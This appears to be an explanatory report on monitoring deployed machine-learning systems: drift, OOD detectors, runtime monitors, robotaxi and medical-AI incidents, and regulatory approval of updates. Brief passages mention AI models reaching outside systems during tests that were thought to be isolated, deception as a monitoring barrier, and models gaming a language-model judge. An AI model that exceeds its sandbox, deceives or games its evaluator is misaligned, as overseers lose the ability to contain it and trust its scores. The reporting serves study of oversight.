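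In concept drift, P(y | x) changes, so the correct answer for the same image can change. Suppose a blurred brown shape at the end of an aisle used to be a cardboard box 99 times out of 100. The firm then issues brown overalls, and the same shape is now a worker 20 times out of 100. The detector still gives the shape the same low score, which is now wrong far more often.

In a feedback loop, the model's output changes the data it later receives. If the robot brakes and beeps whenever it detects someone, workers who dislike the noise may start squeezing along the racks, half hidden by pallets, where the detector is more likely to miss them.

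A monitor that receives only images can detect the hooded coats, because they change P(x), but it can't detect that a brown shape is now often a worker. Someone has to establish what the shape was, either by checking in person or by reviewing other evidence afterwards.

### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

Epic, which supplies hospitals with patient-record software, also offered a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the model's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

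Their main measure, the AUROC, is the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. Epic had reported 76 to 83 per cent, but Wong and colleagues found 63 per cent. At the alert threshold they tested, the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases even though it raised alerts in 18 per cent of all stays. Only 12 per cent of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

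The fault lay mostly with the model and its stated conditions. Epic had published little about how it developed and tested the model, so a hospital couldn't judge whether the results would hold for its own patients. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital first. If the model needs such tuning, that is an assumption about the environment, and Epic should have given it to hospitals in writing.

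The model's environment also changed when the pandemic reached American hospitals in 2020, as many more patients had fevers and other signs that resemble sepsis. In another study, Wong and colleagues found that daily alerts across 24 hospitals rose by 43 per cent while the number of patients fell by 35 per cent. The University of Michigan's hospital switched off the alerts in April 2020.

In 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. A later Michigan study of the original version found that it did no better than guessing when researchers counted only the scores it produced before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Much of its apparent accuracy may have come from data that already reflected doctors' suspicions. These results are weak evidence about the new version.

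### Robotaxis and school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator.

The cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. Software released on 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. While a car waited for a school bus, the new software could calculate that the car was in the bus's way, so the car moved off to clear the road. The recall report does not specify whether a learned model made these predictions. Either way, the problem arose because an update to one part interacted with an older feature that had not caused this problem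 before, not because the streets had changed.

Nothing on board would have looked unusual, because the car detected the bus and then followed its program. Waymo's fleet monitoring found the first known event, on 22 September, about a month after the release. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and traced the cause, and by 17 November all 3,067 affected cars had new software. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. NHTSA opened an investigation that October, when the cars were driving about two million miles a week, and judged that there had probably been earlier incidents.

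The new software did not end the violations. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The car did detect that it needed help, but the assumption that a person would give the right answer failed.

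In November 2026 the regulator began to examine whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That may reflect a real improvement, but a citation requires somebody to record the violation, so a review of the cars' own logs would be stronger evidence than a lack of citations.

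Two other Waymo recalls had different causes. In the first, an empty car reached a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-an-hour road on 20 April 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected the water and slowed down but kept going. The car responded badly to what it had detected, and its permitted conditions had also been too broad, because they let it use such roads when flooding was likely.

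The second recall concerned construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars failed to recognise signs for closed ramps. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes prioritised avoiding another hazard. Roadworks are an ordinary part of driving, so the main fault again lay with the software.

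The people who set up a test can also state a false condition. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had reached real outside systems during security tests that the testers had wrongly assumed were cut off from the internet. Anthropic also faulted the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real.

### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can add an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, a program that scores how unfamiliar an input is. If the score crosses a threshold, the robot treats the image as outside the detector's experience. The simplest method, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed in 2016, uses the model's own confidence. A classifier produces a raw score z for each category, and a formula called softmax converts these scores into probabilities:

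*pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)*

An image counts as unfamiliar if its highest probability is low. Suppose the raw scores are 4 for a person, 1 for a pallet and 0 for a truck. Softmax then gives "person" a probability of 94 per cent. A strange image might have raw scores of 1, −2 and −3. These lower scores indicate much less support for every category, but the differences between them are the same, so softmax again gives "person" 94 per cent.

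Another method, the energy score, avoids this by using the logarithm of the whole sum, ln Σ e^(zⱼ). This is 4.07 for the first image and 1.07 for the second, so a threshold of 2 would separate them. A third family of methods uses numbers from the network's inner layers to measure how far an image lies from the training images.

All these scores measure unfamiliarity, which is different from error. Version 1.1 misses more kneeling workers even though the test set contained 100,000 encounters with them, and an OOD detector might not flag a picture of one. It might also flag a red forklift that the person detector handles well.

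### When a program can learn to recognise the unfamiliar

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that no method trained only on familiar data can approach the best possible detector of unfamiliar data in every case, even as the training data grow. One obstacle is overlap, where the same kind of input occurs in both familiar and unfamiliar data.

Suppose that 1 per cent of familiar pictures and half of unfamiliar ones are blurred, and that the blurred pictures of both kinds look alike. The best way to treat the blurred pictures then depends on what share of all pictures are unfamiliar.

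| Share of unfamiliar pictures | Blurred and familiar | Blurred and unfamiliar | Fewer errors if blurred pictures count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,990 | 500 | Familiar |
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 50,000 | Unfamiliar |

The training data contain only familiar pictures, so they are the same in both rows. A program can't learn from them which row describes the warehouse, and any rule it learns will be far from the best in one of the two.

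Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, if there are infinitely many possible inputs and the model's flexibility is limited. But they found that it can be learned under some conditions, for instance when there is no overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite, and the model is flexible enough. OOD detectors can therefore still be useful, though a claim about how well one works also depends on assumptions about what the unfamiliar inputs will be like.

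*OpenOOD v1.5*, a 2023 comparison by Jingyang Zhang and colleagues, tested many scoring methods on classifiers trained on ImageNet. One of the best methods reached an AUROC of about 96 per cent on very different images, such as close-ups of textures, but only 78 per cent on objects that resembled the familiar categories. A later method called SCALE reached about 81 per cent on those similar objects. Results also got much worse when the detector had to accept familiar objects that were blurred or shown in unfamiliar styles. A robot with such a monitor might stop for a change in lighting that its person detector could have handled.

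### One real alarm in 106

Even a much better monitor would raise mostly false alarms if real exits from the certified conditions are rare. Suppose the robot is outside its conditions in 1 minute out of 10,000. The monitor catches 95 per cent of these minutes and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of normal ones. The share of alarms that are real is:

*0.0001 × 0.95 / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0094*

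About 1 alarm in 106 would be real. In an eight-hour, 480-minute shift, each robot would make about five false stops, while a real exit would occur about once in 21 shifts. This hypothetical monitor is already better than the benchmark results for similar-looking objects, because any monitor that catches 95 per cent of exits with 1 per cent false alarms must have an AUROC of at least 94 per cent.

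For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 normal minutes. Engineers could raise the threshold, but the monitor would then catch fewer real exits. They could also require alarms in two successive minutes. If false alarms were independent, this would cut false stops to about one in 21 shifts. But a smear on the lens can cause false alarms minute after minute. The robot, moving at 1.5 metres per second, could also travel 90 metres before the second alarm.

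Frequent false alarms also affect how people respond to the monitor. A supervisor who has checked a hundred stops and found nothing wrong will probably check the next one less carefully, and might ask a technician to make the monitor less sensitive.

Simpler monitors can do much better for conditions engineers can measure directly. A light sensor can detect that the light in an aisle has fallen below 200 lux with hardly any false alarms, if its makers allow for the sensor's error. The base-rate problem is worst for conditions nobody has listed, which are the ones that need an OOD detector.

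### What should happen after an alarm

A runtime monitor is a component that checks during operation whether assumptions or safety limits still hold. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor sets how much control a learned component may have. A capable learned controller runs the system in normal operation. If the monitor detects that its assumptions no longer hold, control switches to a simpler controller that engineers have verified.

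In the warehouse, the simple controller might ignore the camera, limit the robot to 0.3 metres per second and stop it whenever the laser scanner finds anything ahead. The robot would be slow and would stop for empty boxes, but engineers could check the controller's few rules thoroughly. The controller must not depend on whatever has just failed, so a backup that used the same camera would not help if the lens were smeared.

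The switch also has to come early enough for the robot to stop safely. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot needs 1 metre to stop after a person comes into view. If the monitor checks its conditions only twice a second, the robot may travel another 0.75 metres before the simple controller takes over. Some systems calculate every position the machine could reach in the next few moments, and switch while the simple controller can still keep it safe.

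Shielding is a milder response: a checker rejects or changes individual actions but leaves the learned controller in charge. Suppose a stack of pallets hides people until they are 0.8 metres away. With the brakes and reaction time from the earlier example, the robot can stop within that distance only if its speed is at most about 1.3 metres per second. A shield could enforce that limit near the pallets while the learned controller still chooses the route.

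Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some properties can't be monitored. These properties may depend on hidden facts or future events, or take too long to compute. For example, the robot can measure the light but can't detect a person behind a rack, so reducing that danger still requires a lower speed or a different layout.

The operator can also narrow the domain so that the system meets the difficult condition less often. Waymo did this on the day of the flood in April 2026. While it worked on a permanent remedy, it used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the fleet away from fast roads with a high risk of flooding. It also restricted freeway driving on 19 May and began to resume it on 25 June, after it had started to install new software. Waymo lost business through both restrictions, but neither required a car to recognise the danger, because a forecast or a list of planned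 roadworks can come from outside the vehicle.

Narrowing the domain works less well for dangers that nobody can predict or map. Waymo had already restricted freeway driving once, after the events in Phoenix, and lifted the restriction after improving how its cars handled closures. The cars in the Bay Area entered construction lanes a few weeks later.

### When stopping is dangerous

The warehouse robot can usually stop within a metre and wait, but a car stopped in a fast lane may cause a crash, and an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land. The simple controller in a car or aircraft therefore needs a verified way to reach a safe place, which is much harder to build than a relay that cuts the power.

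An attempt to reach a safer place can also do harm. In October 2023, a car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The following month, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles because their software could make them pull out of traffic after a collision when they should have stayed still. The right response depended on the pedestrian's location, which the system had misjudged.

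Stopping can be dangerous even in the warehouse. The robot might block a fire exit, or stop just around a corner where a forklift driver doesn't expect it. If it has pinned someone against a rack, cutting the power may lock the brakes and leave the person trapped.

False stops also bring people into the aisles. If a warehouse has 50 robots and each makes about five false stops per shift, workers would handle roughly 240 stops. At two minutes each, they would spend a total of eight hours per shift on foot among the robots. The makers would have to weigh that extra exposure against the injuries the monitor prevents. When an alarm is uncertain, it may be safer for the robot to slow down first and stop only if a second sensor confirms the problem.

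### Separate records for separate situations

Besides triggering a stop, monitors can collect evidence about how well a model is doing. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose dividing an operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and keeping a separate record of successes and failures for each. While the records build up, the detector can run in shadow mode, where its output has no effect on the machine.

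They express each record in subjective logic, a way of calculating with beliefs that keeps uncertainty visible. After r successes and s failures, the belief that the component works is b, the disbelief is d, and the uncertainty is u:

*b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2)*

The three always add up to 1. The expected success rate is b + au, where a is the rate an assessor would assume without evidence, often one half. With few observations, u is large and the estimate depends heavily on a.

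If the system is unsure which situation it is in, it splits each observation between the possible situations according to their probabilities. For example, if it gives fog a probability of 80 per cent and clear weather 20 per cent, a missed person adds 0.8 failures to the record for fog and 0.2 to the record for clear weather. An overall estimate weights each situation's failure rate by how often that situation occurs. In the warehouse, the overall miss rate could have been recalculated from the separate records as soon as the dim aisles' share of encounters rose, before anyone was hurt.

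Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 observations in eight situations with known failure rates. The estimates approached the true rates and stayed less certain for rare situations, as they should. They then tested a modern object detector, YOLOv12, on photographs from American roads. These are some of the results for people:

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
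|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.65 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.65 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.58 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The detection rate in fog at dawn or dusk is only 0.25, although the overall figure of 0.65 looks well established. If the detector found 65 per cent of people in such fog, the chance of it finding five or fewer out of 22 would be below 1 in 10,000. That calculation treats the 22 people as independent, but several may have appeared in the same few photographs. The sensible response is to keep the detector out of such fog until someone has collected more pictures.

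The starting assumption, *a*, affects the estimated success rate most in the rarest situations. The test set contained only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. With *a* set to 0.5, the estimated success rate is 0.33 despite there being no successes. With *a* set to 0.1, it is 0.07. For a safety claim, 0.1 seems the better starting value.

Like any list of conditions, the method can't detect a situation that nobody has defined, and it needs more data for every condition engineers add. It also gives old evidence as much weight as new. Suppose the warehouse's record for bright aisles shows 10 misses in a million encounters, and a scratch on the lens then raises the true miss rate to 1 in 100. After another 1,000 encounters and 10 more misses, the estimated rate would only double, to about 1 in 50,000.

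### Letting one bad window count

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) address this slow reaction in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* by giving more weight to unfavorable evidence. They start from a safety case in which each claim has a belief, a disbelief and an uncertainty. They attach a safety performance indicator to a claim. The indicator is a measurement with a threshold that the system should not cross.

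One example is a learned detector of traffic cones. In tests before deployment, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.7 per cent. During operation, the indicator counts a video frame as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. After every ten frames, the program computes an opinion from the numbers of good and bad frames and uses it to update the claim.

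Suppose 2 frames out of 10 are violations. If the program only added 8 successes and 2 failures to the earlier test results, belief in the claim would hardly move from 0.96. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues therefore add a second step, which uses the belief that a violation has occurred to move part of the belief in the claim to disbelief. The belief in a violation is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the program moved that share, belief in the claim would immediately fall to about 0.80. Windows without violations raise it again only slowly.

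This was tested in a driving simulator. In one scenario, the detector missed several cones, probably because some hid others, and confidence in the claim fell immediately, then gradually recovered. In a scenario without violations, confidence rose gradually. After a short night drive, much of the uncertainty remained because the drive provided too few frames.

The quick penalty is reasonable for a warning system, but the resulting number is no longer an ordinary probability. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues say that their rule departs from Bayesian statistics. An operator could slow the fleet down when the number falls to 0.80, but couldn't compare that number with a permitted rate of dangerous failures. The method also assumes that successive windows are independent, but a hidden cone may stay hidden for many windows in a row.

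A more basic difficulty is that the method relied on the simulator's record of where every cone was. A car on a real road has no such record, so the detector can't count the cones it has missed. CUBICS used human labels for the same purpose. Both methods can track failures carefully once someone has found them, but finding them requires correct answers from another source.

### What operators still lack

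The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops in 2025 on monitoring deployed AI systems and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-4, groups the problems by six kinds of monitoring. It distinguishes gaps, which researchers have not explored enough, from barriers, which are known obstacles.

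| Kind of monitoring | Gaps | Barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Few tools for comparing models; no agreed baselines and thresholds | Detecting drift; missing ground truth; effort of long-term tracking |
| Operation | Tracking costs beyond computing | Logs scattered across many computers |
| Human factors | Little research on feedback between people and AI; limited knowledge of users and their behaviour | Effort of collecting users' feedback |
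| Security | None specific to this kind | Detecting deceptive behaviour |
| Compliance | Little tracking of breaches of terms of service | Complicated and changing policies |
| Large-scale impacts | Measuring benefits to people; recording widespread harm | Tracing the effects of models that anyone can download |

The list comes from experts' opinions and a selection of papers, so it doesn't measure how common or serious each problem is. It mainly covers generative AI, such as language models, but the barriers it lists under functionality apply directly to the warehouse.

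Drift is slow to detect without ground truth, meaning reliable correct answers. Suppose reviewers watch video of 1,000 random encounters a week. At version 1.0's original rate of 1 miss in 50,000, they would find about one miss every 50 weeks. If the rate rose tenfold, they would find about one every five weeks, and a single miss would not prove that anything had changed. At that higher rate, ten million encounters a year would produce about 2,000 misses.

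The warehouse could use its reviewers better if the robot saved video for them whenever the laser scanner stopped it but the camera's detector had reported nobody. Most of these videos would show boxes, but reviewers might soon notice several workers in brown overalls. The reviewers would not learn about people whom both sensors missed, so the warehouse would also need staff to report near misses.

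Participants in the NIST workshops said it was often unclear what to do after detecting an anomaly, or where to report it. Companies have little incentive to publish their failures, and the existing incident databases use different criteria. A warehouse that found the problem with brown overalls could warn the detector's makers, but another customer with the same detector and overalls might not hear of it until after an accident.

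## How do regulators approve systems that will change?

The certificate for version 1.0 does not cover version 1.1, so somebody has to decide whether warehouses may install the update. Regulators make such decisions in four main ways. Aviation authorities approve one frozen version at a time. The FDA can approve a medical device together with a list of future changes to it. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which legally makes the system a new one. Under international vehicle rules, an authority approves the manufacturer's procedure for updates.

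All four respond to the difficulty of approving a system that will change after review. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA ordinarily evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use. That works for a light curtain, but the detector's makers may want to release a new version every few months.

### One frozen version at a time

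The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first released in August 2024 (FAA, 2024), divides AI in aircraft into "learned" and "learning" systems, which correspond to locked and continuously learning models.

For learned AI, which does not change during operation, the designer must show that the model is safe before it enters service. The designer may then record data in flight and train a better model, but must repeat the safety work for each new version. That is impossible with learning AI, which changes during operation, so an assessor would have to judge the learning process itself. The FAA treats this as a research topic and suggests that it may require new regulations, such as rules for recertifying a system periodically.

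Before approval, the developer must also consider the range of operating conditions over the product's whole life. If conditions later fall outside that range, the programme that monitors the safety of aircraft in service handles the change, as it would for conventional equipment.

Freezing a model settles which version the approval covers, but assessors still need a way to judge that version. The FAA expects its general regulations to be adequate for learned AI, since they require equipment to do its job without unacceptable hazards. Its detailed software guidance is not, because engineers can't trace thousands of weights back to requirements. The agency therefore wants to gain experience with lower-risk uses first, such as small drones and experimental aircraft.

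A standard to fill this gap is late. SAE International, an American engineering body, and EUROCAE are writing it jointly, as ARP6983 and ED-324. Their presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the planned publication date. They were then working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

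The 2025 draft of the first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not adapt afterwards. It also goes no higher than design assurance level C, the middle of aviation's five levels, which applies when a failure would be "major" but not "hazardous" or "catastrophic". A company could not use it for a detector whose failure might bring down an airliner. A second issue is to cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

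Europe's aviation rules are also unfinished. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07), which it describes as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation.

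In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a third issue of its concept paper for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and logic) and advanced automation, where the person in charge may be elsewhere or absent. In a paper presented to Asian and Pacific authorities in September, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect data drift and falling performance after deployment. That is the right question for a frozen model, but the paper does not describe a good answer. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American research report, calls for new standards and certification processes, and for more research on real-time monitoring.

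If warehouses followed the aviation approach, they would keep version 1.0 until an assessor had approved version 1.1. The assessor could then discover that the update misses fewer people overall but five times as many kneeling workers, though only if the safety requirements listed kneeling workers separately. An assessor who checked only the average would delay the update and still approve it.

The usual objection to freezing a model is that it loses its fit with its surroundings as they change. Andrea Ferrario and Joshua Hatherley, philosophers who study medical AI, argue in *Update Opacity* (2026) that stopping updates altogether is therefore not viable. Under the FAA's approach, a learned model stays frozen only between releases. Data from service can show how urgently it needs correcting, and the effort of checking a revision should be proportionate to the risk. This meets the objection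 in principle, but the FAA acknowledges that the need for assurance limits how often a designer can update the model. There is also no agreement yet on what a proportionate check of a retrained model involves.

### Approving changes before anyone makes them

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lists changes that a medical device manufacturer may make without a new submission. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and US law now provides for it. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024; current version August 2025) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. The guidance only makes recommendations, so a manufacturer may propose another way to meet the law.

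Normally, a manufacturer needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. With a PCCP, the FDA reviews such changes in advance, as part of the original application. The plan has three parts, and the last column of this table gives a hypothetical example of each for the warehouse detector.

| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example for the detector |
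|---|---|---|
| Description of Modifications | The specific changes planned, and how the changed device must perform | Retraining on new images from indoor aisles, with the same camera and robot |
| Modification Protocol | How the makers will manage data, retrain, test and release an update, with pass marks set beforehand | At most seven misses in 30,000 encounters with kneeling workers, and no rise in the overall miss rate |
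| Impact Assessment | Benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls the risks | New images may improve detection of standing people and worsen detection of kneeling ones |

Test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from several other sites. The manufacturer should tell users on the label that the device has a plan and that updates may alter its performance. If the FDA and the manufacturer can't agree on a plan, the agency may still authorise the device without one.

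A manufacturer that has a plan does not have to use it. But it will probably need a new submission before it makes a significant change that the plan doesn't list, or releases a version that failed the plan's tests. Departing from the plan would generally make the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could have it seized or ask a court to stop its sale. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission too.

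Under the plan in the table, version 1.1 would almost certainly fail, since it has only about a 2 per cent chance of missing seven or fewer of the kneeling workers. Its makers would have to train a better version or apply for approval of this one. If the plan had set a pass mark only for the overall miss rate, version 1.1 would pass, and the makers could send it to every customer without asking the regulator. The assessor therefore does the most important work before version 1.1 exists, when somebody has to think of testing kneeling workers separately and write that test into the protocol.

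### A lung-scan program that changed under its plan

Fibresolve is a program that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, from chest scans. The FDA authorised it in 2024. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model, which also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, a measure of how much air the patient can breathe out. If the breathing measurement is missing, the program uses version 1.

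*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how the update was tested under the plan. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The plan required version 2 to meet the original targets, a sensitivity above 30 per cent and a specificity above 80 per cent. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the program finds, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the program correctly clears. Version 2 also had to be "non-inferior" to the old version, which meant that the data had to rule out, with reasonable confidence, a drop of more than 10 percentage points in either measure.

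The percentages in the paper correspond to these numbers of patients:

| Result | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All scans: disease found, out of 83 | 34 | 37 |
| All scans: correctly cleared, out of 217 | 188 | 191 |
| Detailed diagnostic scans: disease found, out of 40 | 22 | 23 |
| Detailed diagnostic scans: correctly cleared, out of 97 | 80 | 82 |

Version 2 passed easily, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in sensitivity that ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, well inside the margin. The two versions disagreed on about 10 of the 300 patients. Since version 2 was right about six more patients overall, it must have corrected eight of version 1's errors and introduced two negative flips. That split is a good sign but weak evidence, because ten tosses of a fair coin would give one at least as uneven about one time in nine. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues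 describe the improvement as modest.

Comparing every update with version 1.0, the originally authorised version, prevents small declines in performance from adding up. If a plan for the detector instead let each version miss up to 20 per cent more kneeling workers than the version before it, the permitted miss rate after five updates would be about 2.5 times the original, or 1 in 4,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. The FDA applies the same principle when another manufacturer seeks clearance by comparing a new device with one that has a plan. The new device has to match the version that the FDA authorised, as it was before any changes under the plan.

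Fibresolve's margin of 10 percentage points would be far too loose for the detector, however. The miss rates of versions 1.0 and 1.1 for kneeling workers differ by only 0.04 points, which is 1/250 of that margin. Such a margin may be tolerable for a program that advises a doctor and misses more than half of the cases anyway, but a safety function needs one based on its permitted failure rate.

The update also shows how much a plan leaves to the manufacturer. Several of the researchers work for IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve, and the details of its design and training are proprietary. They tested the new version on the same patients as the old one, which makes the comparison precise but gives little evidence of how the program performs on patients elsewhere. Both versions found only 11.8 per cent of cases among patients whose lung function was still good, the group where the program was weakest.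 The update passed anyway because the plan did not require better detection in that group.

### Few plans so far, and some doubts about them

Most AI devices have no such plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 devices the agency authorised in 2024 (16.7 per cent) had a PCCP. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. A research letter by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, covering 2023 to 2025, also found that most manufacturers did not use plans, and called this a "missed opportunity" (RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). Some manufacturers may be reluctant because they have to plan before they know which changes they will want. The FDA intends to extend the idea, and its priorities for 2026 include final guidance on plans for medical devices in general, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI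 as health care*.

The United Kingdom has not yet written PCCPs into its medical device regulations, although the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) supports their use. In February 2026 the MHRA held a workshop with manufacturers, doctors and regulators. The agency's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports that participants strongly agreed that many small updates can add up to a different device, but were unsure when the total should trigger a reassessment. They thought a plan should not include any change whose effects the manufacturer can't monitor. They also disagreed about devices with very broad purposes. If a program is meant for "all patients", it is unclear whether using it on a new group counts as a change.

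These are good reasons to make plans narrow, and the FDA's rules partly ensure that they are. The manufacturer has to describe the planned changes specifically, set the pass marks in advance, and return to the agency before widening the plan. But a manufacturer can still choose the wrong groups to test, and the FDA's reviewers may not notice.

A newer gap concerns language models that judge other models. A manufacturer may train several candidate updates, have a language model grade their answers, and release the one with the best grades. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance sets no standard for validating such a judge. In a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the agency asks how manufacturers should evaluate a machine supervisor, but does not specify what evidence should support an update selected by one. *When evaluation becomes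 intervention* proposes an independent clinical evaluation of each such update. That seems wise, since a model could learn to score better with the judge without becoming safer, though the paper acknowledges that the evidence on these risks is still at an early stage.

Ferrario and Hatherley raise a different problem: even after a well-tested update, users may be misled by what they learned from experience about when to rely on the system. A warehouse worker who has often knelt in front of the robot and seen it stop will expect version 1.1 to stop as well. Because telling users about every change would overload them, Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds for deciding which changes to disclose to whom. Under the FDA's advice on labels, the warehouse manager would get a version history, but somebody would still have to tell the workers that kneeling in front of the robot has become more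 dangerous.

In September 2026, a commission on AI in healthcare set up by the MHRA, Britain's medical products regulator, found that the current rules were designed mainly for products that change little and can be assessed once, according to *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, an article on the health technology news site HTN. The commission wants the MHRA to create a clear way of authorising changes in advance, because keeping a model safe requires timely updates and the current rules don't make them easy.

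The commission also recommends staged authorisation, which it compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. A new model would first work under close supervision and tight limits, and would get fuller authorisation once it had proved safe in practice (*Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026). Manufacturers would have to monitor devices throughout their working lives, the public could look up safety incidents, and the MHRA would get stronger powers, including fines. The government has yet to publish its response to these recommendations.

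A staged release might catch the fault in version 1.1. In a trial with a million encounters, about 10,000 would involve kneeling workers, and version 1.1 would miss about five of them, compared with about one for version 1.0. A supervisor and a laser scanner could prevent those misses from injuring anyone. The trial would still have to record each miss and the person's posture, and a reviewer might attribute as few as five misses to chance.

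### When is a modification substantial?

The AI Act requires a new assessment only when a system is substantially modified. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change, made after the system goes on sale or into use, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk AI or alter the purpose for which it was assessed.

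Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if it stays with the same customer. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation at the first assessment. This works much like a PCCP, except that the system may make the planned changes itself. The model can therefore keep learning in use, but the provider must foresee what that learning may do.

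Recital 128 of the EU AI Act gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may require reassessment of conformity. It refers to any change that "may affect" compliance, while Article 3(23) requires that compliance "is affected". Recitals explain an EU law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but do not override its articles. The difference in wording matters for learned models because the provider often can't tell whether an update has affected compliance without thorough testing.

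Under this test, how version 1.1 is treated depends first on the documentation for version 1.0. Suppose the makers had planned to retrain every three months and release each version that did not raise the average miss rate. If the first assessment accepted that plan, version 1.1 would be a planned change, not a substantial modification, despite its effect on kneeling workers. Without a plan, the makers would have to ask whether the update affects compliance. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and makers who saw 30 per cent fewer misses could easily conclude that nothing was wrong. The recital's wording, however, would support a new assessment, because retraining a person detector clearly may affect its accuracy.

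The provider makes this decision first, and for many high-risk systems it also carries out the assessment. For uses such as recruitment or credit scoring, the provider generally checks its own compliance, a procedure called internal control. AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through that product's procedure, which often involves a notified body.

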